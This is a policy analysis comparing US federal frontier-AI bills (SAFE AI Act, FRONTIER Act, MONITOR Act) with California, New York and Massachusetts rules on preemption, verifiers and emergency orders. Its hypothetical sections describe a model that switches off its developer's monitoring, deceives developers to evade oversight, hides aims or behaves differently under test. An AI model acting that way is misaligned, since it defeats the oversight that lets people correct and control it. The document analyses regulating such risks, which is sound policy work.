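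*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out another gap. The state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. A duty to preserve records is well suited to a federal rule, because a company can hardly keep separate logs for Illinois and New York.

State rules would remain stricter in other respects. New York's 72-hour deadline would still matter if the federal law allowed 15 days, as would California's 24-hour rule even if the federal deadline were 72 hours. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators might see the underlying evidence, but California would not unless the law allowed the evaluators to share it.

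Employee protection is probably the most important state rule that would survive, though the sponsors do not mention it in their release. SB 53 bans retaliation. It also requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously within the company, and to send the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the company's response.

Companies could sometimes avoid reporting the same incident twice. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then complies with California's as well. The sponsors could make this easier by requiring the federal regulator to pass reports on to the states promptly, so that one report would meet both federal and state requirements.

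### What states may do next

New proposals for emergency shutdowns of dangerous models and for independent monitors inside AI labs appeared in California in November 2026. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Under a federal floor, California could adopt both proposals. Independent state monitors would then work alongside the federal evaluators, and both governments would hire from the same small group of qualified people. The two governments could share the work, as they can in banking, where federal law lets regulators accept a state's examination of a bank in place of their own in alternate years. An AI law could let a qualified state monitor do some of the required tests, as long as the federal regulator could see the results and repeat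 them.

The power to shut down a model is harder for the federal and state governments to share. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and their leading models run as online services for the whole country. If a California official ordered one of them to switch off a model, a hospital in Ohio might lose it too. Under the SAFE AI Act, a decision by the Secretary of Commerce that the model was safe enough, based on the same evidence, would not prevent the state from acting, because the Secretary could block models but would not formally approve the rest.

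A state shutdown power could help if the Secretary ignored a real danger, perhaps to protect a friendly company, but it would give one state's officials great influence over a national service. A reasonable compromise would let a state halt a model's use by its own residents and ask a federal court to extend the order to everyone else. The company would need to restrict the model by location, which is easier than checking nationality but far from perfect, since users can disguise where they are.

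Massachusetts may go above the floor sooner. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state senate has approved a provision that would require evaluators independent of the developer to check the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. The provision is in an economic development bill, but the House version, which passed 148 to 2, contains nothing on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will fail if they do not agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

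The provision could become law before Congress votes on the SAFE AI Act. Massachusetts would then require outside tests perhaps two years before the federal ones began, and the federal regulator could learn from the state evaluators' experience.

### The three-year freeze

In June 2026 many members of Congress expected a federal AI law to limit the states. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). After that, states could presumably have regulated it again unless Congress extended the freeze.

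A federal rule about development would leave states free to regulate many uses of AI, such as a landlord's use of software to choose tenants. But development and use are hard to separate for a frontier model. For example, a state law might require a company to publish a safety plan without setting any rules for training. The company may still have to test the model during training to write an honest plan, and could argue that the law therefore regulates development.

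The Washington Examiner reported that the draft bill would not override the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the law firm DLA Piper thought it could. DLA Piper's reading deserves more weight, since its lawyers were advising companies on the text. The disagreement is itself a problem, because a developer facing a fine in California would have had a strong reason to ask a court to settle the question, and enforcement might have stalled for much of the three years.

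Three years is also a long time in this field. If such a freeze had begun in June 2023 and covered laws of this kind, it would have prevented California and New York from enacting their laws, and Illinois legislators from passing theirs, until June 2026.

Two more Democrats and two more Republicans supported the draft, according to DLA Piper, but the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Haworth also said that it gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bipartisan attempt but wanted the states to keep leading.

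Trahan and Obernolte, who supported the bill, wrote in Bloomberg Government that much of the state legislation was serious work, but that the risks "don't stop at state lines". A state law can reach only companies with some connection to the state, but a model can harm people anywhere. Trahan and Obernolte wanted a framework written by both parties that would survive a change of government.

By September some senators were considering a bill that offered the states much stronger federal rules than the June draft had, in exchange for overriding their AI laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft of the bill would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would have let the federal government block unsafe models.

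Two days after Stan's article, ARI and its allies asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor that let states go further. They warned against eliminating "strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, to the Institute for Family Studies, which conservatives tend to like. By December the position had gained support in Congress too. Even Trahan, who had co-written the June freeze, was sponsoring a revised FRONTIER Act that left stronger state laws in place.

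### Utah and the White House

Representing Utah helps explain why Maloy, a Republican, would sponsor a federal floor. The state has few frontier developers to protect or supervise, but a longer record on AI law than most. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a law on generative AI, which requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

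Utah Republicans had also fought preemption before. In 2025 the U.S. House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and budget bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, objected that it would freeze the state's "forward-thinking work", as reported in KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*. He meant a program in which companies and the state develop safeguards together. The U.S. Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

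President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bullock notes that until the spring of 2026 the administration had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws on it.

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), came before the Utah Legislature early in 2026. It would have created an AI Transparency Act for frontier models, with whistleblower protections, and required large AI companies to write plans for public safety and for protecting children. Fiefia told a committee that the bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. He wanted companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", to do the same for the public, and to report incidents, according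 to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

The White House sent a letter opposing HB 286 mid-session, saying it went against the administration's AI agenda. Mike Schultz, the Republican speaker of the Utah House, said he understood the federal concerns and that legislators would keep studying the bill, while a separate bill on companion chatbots would move ahead. HB 286 had failed by 6 March. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the confusion the letter had caused. Supporters of AI safety in the state responded with billboards attacking David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI.

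Because the letter had no legal force, a clause protecting state law would not have saved Utah's HB 286 by itself. But it might have helped, because legislators could have answered that Congress had invited the states to add their own safeguards. The clause would also weaken any Justice Department lawsuit claiming that a state law conflicted with federal policy.

Conservatives elsewhere have made a broader case for the states. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* relies on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The article points out that states have long handled consumer protection, child safety and fraud, and argues that there is no reason to expect federal regulators to do better with AI. The amendment is a weaker legal argument than it sounds,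 because Congress clearly may regulate an interstate business like AI and override state law when it does. It is a much stronger political argument, especially among Republicans who remember opposing federal rules on other subjects.

Governor Spencer Cox, another Utah Republican, has called for federal guardrails, which is consistent with Fiefia's position. A Utah politician can reasonably want Washington to deal with models that might help someone build a weapon and want the state to decide how chatbots may treat Utah's children. The SAFE AI Act would allow both. Under the June freeze, an AI company could have argued that Fiefia's child-protection plans regulated development, despite what he told the committee.

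### One national rule or a floor

The best argument for a single national rule is that developers offer the same frontier model in every state. A carmaker can sell different cars in different states, but an AI developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. If California required a developer to remove an ability from its models, the cheapest response might be to remove it for everyone. The strictest large state could then set the rule for the whole country, even if, like California, it is home to only about one in nine Americans.

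Two prominent supporters of preemption, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, make this argument, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They worry that one state's view of which risks are worth taking may not represent the country's. They and Kevin Frazier, who stresses the value of uniform rules, would ban state AI laws in favor of the federal regime they expect. The federal government also has knowledge that states lack, such as nuclear weapons secrets and classified intelligence about foreign hackers.

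The cost of complying with many sets of rules is a weaker argument when applied to frontier developers than to other companies. Suppose ten states each had different rules, and each set required five full-time staff at $300,000 a year each. The total would be $15 million a year, which is 0.03% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 3% for one with $500 million. Three percent is a real burden, but the state laws place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the cost of complying with any rule, state or federal, weighs more on start-ups.

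Preemption is also useful in negotiation, because a company that dislikes dealing with several states might accept much stricter federal rules in return for it. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would copy the main state requirements into federal law and then preempt the state versions, which the Institute for Security and Technology calls "reverse federalism". The SAFE AI Act would add federal duties for companies and keep all their state ones, so its sponsors are giving up their best means of winning industry support.

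The best argument for a federal floor is that it would avoid a gap between state and federal rules. If the SAFE AI Act passed in early 2027 and immediately overrode state law, California's and New York's rules would lapse 18 months before most of the federal ones took effect. Developers would have fewer duties in 2027 than they have now, while models are improving quickly. The gap could last longer if the regulator were slow to write its rules.

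The same problem can return after the law is fully in force. CAISI may get too little money, or a Secretary of Commerce may decline to use the new powers. If the federal law is a floor, a state attorney general can still act, as California's did against OpenAI in November, but if it is a ceiling, enforcement depends on one department. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. That argument is much weaker once Congress passes a good law, unless nobody enforces it.

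States can also try things that Congress would not. The federal drafters already have a tested threshold and reporting rule because California and New York acted first. If Massachusetts requires independent tests and they turn out to be useless, other states will learn this without having to require the tests themselves.

On balance, the federal floor is the better choice for now, mainly because the federal regulator does not exist yet and may be weak. The case for preemption will strengthen if the regulator proves competent, and some overlaps between state and federal rules are not worth keeping even now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* takes a middle position. It would allow preemption only if the federal framework met minimum conditions, and only for the work Congress had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting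 evaluators. People harmed by a model could still sue under state law, and following the federal rules would not by itself protect the developer.

Congress has passed a similar rule for chemicals. Under a 2016 law, states generally may not add new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the Environmental Protection Agency evaluates its risks. The agency has about three years, and the pause ends if it misses the deadline. An AI law could work the same way. Once the federal regulator began work on a standard for isolating test environments, for example, states would have to wait before adding their own, but only until a fixed date. Unlike the June freeze, this would limit states only on subjects where the federal government was working on a standard. Companies that wanted a single rule would also have a reason to help the regulator finish on time.

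## The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts compared with the SAFE AI Act

In early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act had two serious rivals, the FRONTIER Act in the House and the MONITOR Act in the Senate. All three would have people outside the company examine the most advanced models. They differ on who these examiners should work for, what standard a model has to meet, and whether a developer needs permission to release it.

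### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It kept the core of the Great American AI Act but dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a "visibility bill at heart", since most of its duties are to publish, report and submit to audits.

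The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration |
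| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A start-up without revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however much it spent on training. The government could still halt the start-up's models in an emergency, but the start-up would need no safety framework or auditor. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish anything.

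An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing than the threshold.

The bill has two kinds of outside check. An auditor would visit every large developer once a year to see whether it had followed its own framework. For the very large ones, a federally licensed private body called an independent verification organization would also judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 80% on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and a new model scores 75%. The auditor would report that the company had followed its framework.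 The verifier would ask whether 80% was a sensible limit, which is closer to what METR asked at Anthropic.

Each organization applying to be a verifier would propose its own tests and methods. The Under Secretary would license it only after finding that these were adequate and that the organization was independent of the AI industry. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

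That last rule gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. A regulator who receives sixty warnings about one company may overlook a serious one.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the bill, the verifiers would accept a developer's safeguards if those safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

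Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of helping to kill 10,000 people. Federal transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the expected loss is $1.3 billion, so the model easily passes the test. It would still pass if the chance were 20%, with an expected loss of $26 billion, though few people would accept such odds. When the benefits are large enough, the test does not by itself require a developer to take even a cheap precaution.

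The argument for counting benefits is that a fixed limit on risk might block a model that would save far more people than it endangered, for instance by finding new drugs. But a law could require a developer to show both that the benefits outweigh the risk and that it has taken every reasonable precaution. The Under Secretary might be able to add the second requirement through the minimum rules for frameworks, which the bill requires within 180 days.

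### The emergency order and the limits on states

The July bill's emergency power is much more detailed than anything the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have described in public. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could take the case to the federal district court in Washington.

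The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that today poses a foreseeable and material risk of killing 51 people at some later date already meets this definition, so the Secretary could act long before an attack was under way. A court might well give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", which suggests a very high bar, so the drafters should say which meaning they intend.

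Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would make it harder for the Commerce Department to use export controls as it did against Anthropic in June. But the department could still do so without mentioning catastrophe, by saying that it was keeping hacking tools away from foreign adversaries, which is an ordinary reason for an export control.

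Opted-in state attorneys general could sue to enforce the bill's reporting and verification duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit over the same reporting violation would take priority over a state's. A US Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case to delay a stronger state case, at least until the federal case ended.

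The July bill would have left states much less freedom to write their own rules. It would have barred them from imposing new duties on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But legislators had already passed all three by July, so a court would have had to decide whether a ban on "new" duties displaced them.

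### Trahan's revision

Trahan's November 2026 revision replaced this ban with a federal floor and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

The July definition covered only three routes to catastrophe: help with making weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. A company might tell its models to design their successors, with each generation too capable for its staff to understand. This would involve none of the three routes, so the company could argue that its framework need not address the danger. The new category would make that argument much harder to defend.

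The change could affect more than the frameworks, because in the July text the same definition also determines what verifiers assess and when the Secretary can issue an emergency order. If the revision keeps that structure, a verifier could refer a company's automated research to the Secretary before it produced a dangerous model. The verifier would still need a way to tell when self-improvement had become catastrophic, and companies and outsiders disagree about what should count as a warning sign.

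### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package on AI safety, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill relies on independent verification organizations to examine the models and creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would presumably grant or refuse approval after reading a verifier's findings. Hashim and colleagues do not confirm this division of labor or say what test a model would have to pass.

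American drug law divides the work in a similar way. A company pays for trials of a new drug, and the Food and Drug Administration studies the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Because the agency doesn't have to run the trials, it can review far more drugs than it could test itself. Researchers usually try a new drug on hundreds or thousands of patients before anyone can sell it, and they know fairly well how to measure whether it works. But AI developers have no equally reliable trial for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test.

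The MONITOR Act could use the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test, or require the developer to show that the risk of catastrophe is below a fixed limit. Under the cost-benefit test, the regulator would approve the imagined model with a 20% chance of killing 10,000 people. Under a fixed limit, it would refuse that model, but might also refuse almost every other model if the limit were low and the evidence weak. Without a clear test, the regulator would probably rely on its past approvals, which would favor companies with models already on the market.

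Approval can also give the public false confidence if the evidence comes from people close to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after authorizing Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The MONITOR Act's verifiers would at least be outside organizations, but the regulator would still need enough of its own experts to notice when a verifier missed something.

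Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had written in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside the AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions. Schiff wanted a law to require this of all companies, and compared the present moment with Congress's failure to regulate social media. A monitor who had spent months inside a company would know much more than a verifier called in shortly before release. The value of approval under the MONITOR Act will therefore depend partly on how early the verifiers arrive.

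### One model under three laws

Suppose each bill became law and was fully in force by 2030. In January, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue begins training a model, using 5 × 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model on 1 May, and the company plans to release it to the public on 1 July. On 1 September, outside examiners find that the model can switch off the company's monitoring of its work. The FRONTIER column follows the July text.

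| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, January | The developer must already have a framework, a registration and a verifier. The Secretary may halt training only for an imminent catastrophic risk. | Hashim and colleagues describe no duty at this stage. | CAISI may require limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs, and a level of human oversight. |
| Internal use, 1 May | The developer decides under its own framework and sends the government a summary of internal risks, normally every three months. | Hashim and colleagues describe no duty at this stage. | The developer must first let government evaluators test the model. |
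| Release, 1 July | The developer publishes a report on the model and goes ahead. | The developer waits for approval, and the government may refuse it. | The model must meet federal standards, and the Secretary may block it. |
| Finding, 1 September | The verifier must refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. The Secretary may restrict the model. | The government may block a dangerous model, by a procedure Hashim and colleagues do not describe. | The Secretary may issue an emergency order. |

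The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a model unless it registers. This requirement resembles a license, but to register, the developer only has to identify its owners and contacts and pay a fee. Ignoring the requirement would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent over $1 billion on AI.

The three proposals differ most on 1 May, when the developer wants to give the model access to its code and computers. The FRONTIER Act would allow this without an outside test. The verifier would have to cover internal use, but if it had sent its last report on 30 April, the next might not be due until the end of October. The MONITOR Act would require approval only for the model's release, and by then staff would have been using it for two months. Only the SAFE AI Act would certainly require an outside test before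 internal use.

On 1 July the FRONTIER Act would require the company only to describe the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments, and not to knowingly mislead readers. If approval under the MONITOR Act took 90 days, the company could not release the model until 29 September. The examiners' discovery on 1 September would then come in time to stop the release, if they had kept testing while the application was pending. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could have been looking for the problem since before May, but the release would go ahead if they had missed it.

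The FRONTIER Act also treats the discovery differently depending on how it was made. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be a reportable incident, but not in an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior. If the verifier provoked the model into switching off its monitoring during such a test, the developer would not have to report it as deception. If an employee found the same behavior in the logs of ordinary work, and it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have 72 hours to report it. The exception keeps routine tests out of the incident system, but a test that reveals a dangerous ability can be as important as an accident.

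If the verifier decides that the risk is imminent and tells the Secretary on 4 September, the Secretary could issue a preliminary order that day and a final one when the first expires, keeping the model offline until 17 January without a renewal. If the verifier thinks the risk is serious but not imminent, it can only recommend corrections. Under the July text, the Under Secretary's rules determine when corrective action is mandatory, but this provision appears in a list of rules about the verifiers. It may therefore refer to mistakes in a verifier's own work, in which case the developer could ignore the recommendation.

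The SAFE AI Act seems better suited to a serious problem that poses no immediate danger, because the government could enforce its safety standards with civil penalties.

### Private verifiers or government testers

Private verifiers can pay enough to hire people away from AI companies, and several can try different methods at once. If one government office did all the testing, its blind spots would affect every model in the country. A private organization can also expand quickly when a new danger appears, without waiting for Congress to pass a budget.

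The verifiers' weakness is that they would get all their income from a few developers. If six developers were large enough to need a verifier and three verifiers had two clients each, a verifier that angered one client could lose half its income. The July bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the verification market and on whether verifiers were staying independent.

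Government testers do not depend on the developer for business, but a White House that favored one company could pressure them to find nothing wrong. Private verifiers offer less protection against this than they seem to, because the Commerce Department would license them, and officials could threaten those licenses as well as government testers' careers.

The SAFE AI Act's approach is better for models with the gravest risks, because government evaluators can examine classified evidence and don't depend on clients for business. But it would be sensible to let private verifiers repeat some of the government's tests, because officials would find it harder to hide a bad result if the two disagreed.

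### Fixed standards or a verifier's judgment

The FRONTIER Act's flexibility is most useful for testing whether a model has hidden aims, because nobody yet has a reliable method. If the government required one test in 2028, companies might spend years training their models to pass it while better tests went unused. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology and could lose its license if those methods became obsolete.

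But the developer would choose the verifier. If one organization planned to have experts attack a model's safeguards for 200 hours and another planned 20, a developer in a hurry would prefer the second. The Under Secretary could prevent this by refusing to license the less thorough organization, but this would in effect set a minimum standard through licensing decisions that the public might never see.

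The public can comment on written standards, and every company would know in advance what they required. They suit work that engineers already understand, such as guarding a model's parameters, isolating its test environment and preserving its logs. The SAFE AI Act could set firm rules for this work and leave the tests for misalignment to evaluators' judgment until researchers know more. But meeting the firm rules should not be enough for a developer to pass, or evaluators would have little reason to look further.

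### Permission beforehand or intervention later

A major advantage of requiring approval is that the developer has to produce the evidence. A government that can only intervene must discover a problem and then justify its order, even though the developer has most of the information and much of the expertise. Approval would also come before a developer could publish a model's parameters, and no later order can undo publication.

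Delay is the main drawback. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. If a regulator had started a 90-day review of Sol on its release day, Astra would have been ready more than a month before the review ended. A developer would also need to know whether a small update required a new application. The FRONTIER Act's concept of a "substantial modification" could help here. It includes adding a feature or publishing parameters if the change is large enough to call for a new risk assessment.

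Suppose developers released twelve frontier models a year, each worth $10 billion a year more to users than older models. Delaying each model 60 days for review would cost users about $20 billion a year. The delay would be worthwhile if review removed a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If review caught only half of the dangerous models, the yearly chance without review would have to be 4% to justify the delay. People who disagree about licensing often disagree mostly about these numbers, and nobody has good evidence for them.

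The MONITOR Act's strictest rule, its approval requirement, also applies rather late, when a company may already have used the model internally for months. But requiring approval earlier would mean that companies needed permission even to do research with their own models. A narrower rule would provide much of the benefit. The SAFE AI Act could require approval before a developer publishes the parameters of a model with dangerous abilities, and rely on its blocking power for models that stay on the developer's computers.

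### Transformer's ranking

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals and the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. The example of the imagined model mostly supports their judgment, since the SAFE AI Act would require the government to do the most before the model's release.

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer say the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, which needs some qualification, at least for the July text. The government would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each large developer would have to comply with its own framework. These rules would require a company to follow a process, but it could still choose a lenient limit for its models unless the government's requirements forbade it.

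Hashim and colleagues also call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to tackle the pace of AI progress and self-improvement directly. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act had already named self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk, but that does not by itself slow development. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models improved.

They consider the 18-month delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem, but the July FRONTIER Act would have been slower in one important respect. The next table compares the two on the assumption that both became law on 1 March 2027 and that the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take clients three months after finishing the licensing rules.

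| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | FRONTIER: deadline for rules on frameworks and verifiers |
| 1 March 2028 | FRONTIER: large developers publish frameworks, register and hire auditors |
| 1 September 2028 | SAFE AI Act: most duties begin |
| 28 November 2028 | FRONTIER: very large developers must have a verifier |
| 28 May 2029 | FRONTIER: latest date for the first verifier's report, if the developer hired it on the last day |

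The FRONTIER Act would therefore bring in frameworks and audits six months before the SAFE AI Act, but a verifier might not judge whether those frameworks were adequate until almost nine months after the SAFE AI Act's evaluators had started work. Any delay in licensing would push that judgment back further, because the one-year period begins only when a verifier is ready to take clients.

The MONITOR Act could be stricter than the SAFE AI Act because it would block the release of a model that officials had not had time to examine. The SAFE AI Act would block that release only if its testing rules made the developer wait. The July FRONTIER Act has the best published emergency procedure. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could copy that procedure's time limits, hearing and ban on using other federal powers for the same purpose without weakening their own bill.

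## Support, opposition and the route through Congress

There had been little public reaction to the SAFE AI Act by 4 December 2026, two days after the sponsors released their draft. Hashim and colleagues reviewed it favorably, but their main complaint was the 18-month delay. The Bureau of AI had already criticized the outline's test for an emergency order as too vague. Hashim and colleagues mention no position on the bill from a safety group, a developer, a trade association, the White House or any legislator other than the sponsors.

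Rep. Sara Jacobs's November release named no outside supporters either, although her March release on the transparency bill had listed three. This may be because organizations usually want to read a bill's legal text before they endorse it.

### Likely supporters and opponents

In their September letter, two months before the outline came out, ARI and its allies asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations before internal and external deployment, and a federal floor. The SAFE AI Act draft seems to meet all three demands. The groups also wanted the evaluations to be transparent, and it is unclear how much the public would learn from government evaluators. The letter was about the Senate's plans, so it is not an endorsement of the bill, but the signatories, who include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute,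 would be natural supporters.

OpenAI has supported federal legislation in general terms. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that Congress should act before it adjourned and put "meaningful action over policy perfection" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, have since called for standards to keep people in control of the future. But OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would override the main state requirements, which the SAFE AI Act would leave in place, so the company could want a federal law and still oppose this one.

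Anthropic's position is closer to the bill. Dario Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

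Suppose a developer finished a much stronger model on 1 March. Under a 90-day wait, the developer could not use it to work on its successor until 30 May, though staff could keep using older models. The SAFE AI Act would instead let CAISI require limits on capability growth. A fixed wait would be easier to enforce, although someone would still have to decide which models count as much stronger. It would also guarantee the embedded evaluators time to test, so it would be a useful addition to the bill.

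David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable. Hashim considered the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later.

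The charge fits the November plan less well. Companies with the strongest models have the most to lose from a rule that delays the use of stronger ones, while a start-up that rents its model would lose very little. Axios also reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Sacks could see this as evidence of a cartel, but competitors may also want a common rule because none of them wants to slow down alone.

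Sacks was not talking about the SAFE AI Act, but the two plans overlap enough that the White House could easily make the same accusation against the bill, especially if Anthropic endorsed it. Support from a consumer group or a conservative family organization might help the sponsors more than support from a leading lab.

### The calendar and the committees

The present Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them with new numbers and new lists of cosponsors. This deadline applies to the ATOMIC Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the MONITOR Act, which Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, 31 days before the Congress ends.

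The end of this Congress in January will have little effect on the SAFE AI Act because its sponsors have released only a discussion draft. They can revise the text over the winter and introduce it in the new Congress, when newly elected members can cosponsor it from the start. If they introduced it in December, it would expire within weeks and have almost no chance of a hearing.

All House seats were up for election in November. Neither the sponsors' release nor Hashim and colleagues' account indicates whether all three sponsors will serve in the next Congress. Another Democrat could fairly easily replace Jacobs or Beyer. Without Maloy, the bill would have no Republican sponsor, and recruiting one would become urgent.

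The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles many AI and technology matters, as DLA Piper notes. Trahan and Obernolte, who wrote the original FRONTIER Act together, both sit on it, but none of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors do. The House Science Committee oversees the part of the Commerce Department that contains CAISI, and Beyer served on that committee for eight years, according to Capitol Releases. The Judiciary Committee would probably want to examine the bill's liability provision. When a bill goes to several committees, the Speaker names one as the lead and can set deadlines for the others.

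The sponsors therefore need the help of a committee whose members have a competing bill. The committee could hold hearings on both bills and combine them, for example by adding the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators to the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure. A combined bill is more likely to become law than the sponsors' own text unchanged. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were already coordinating with the committees, which suggests that they expect a compromise of this kind.

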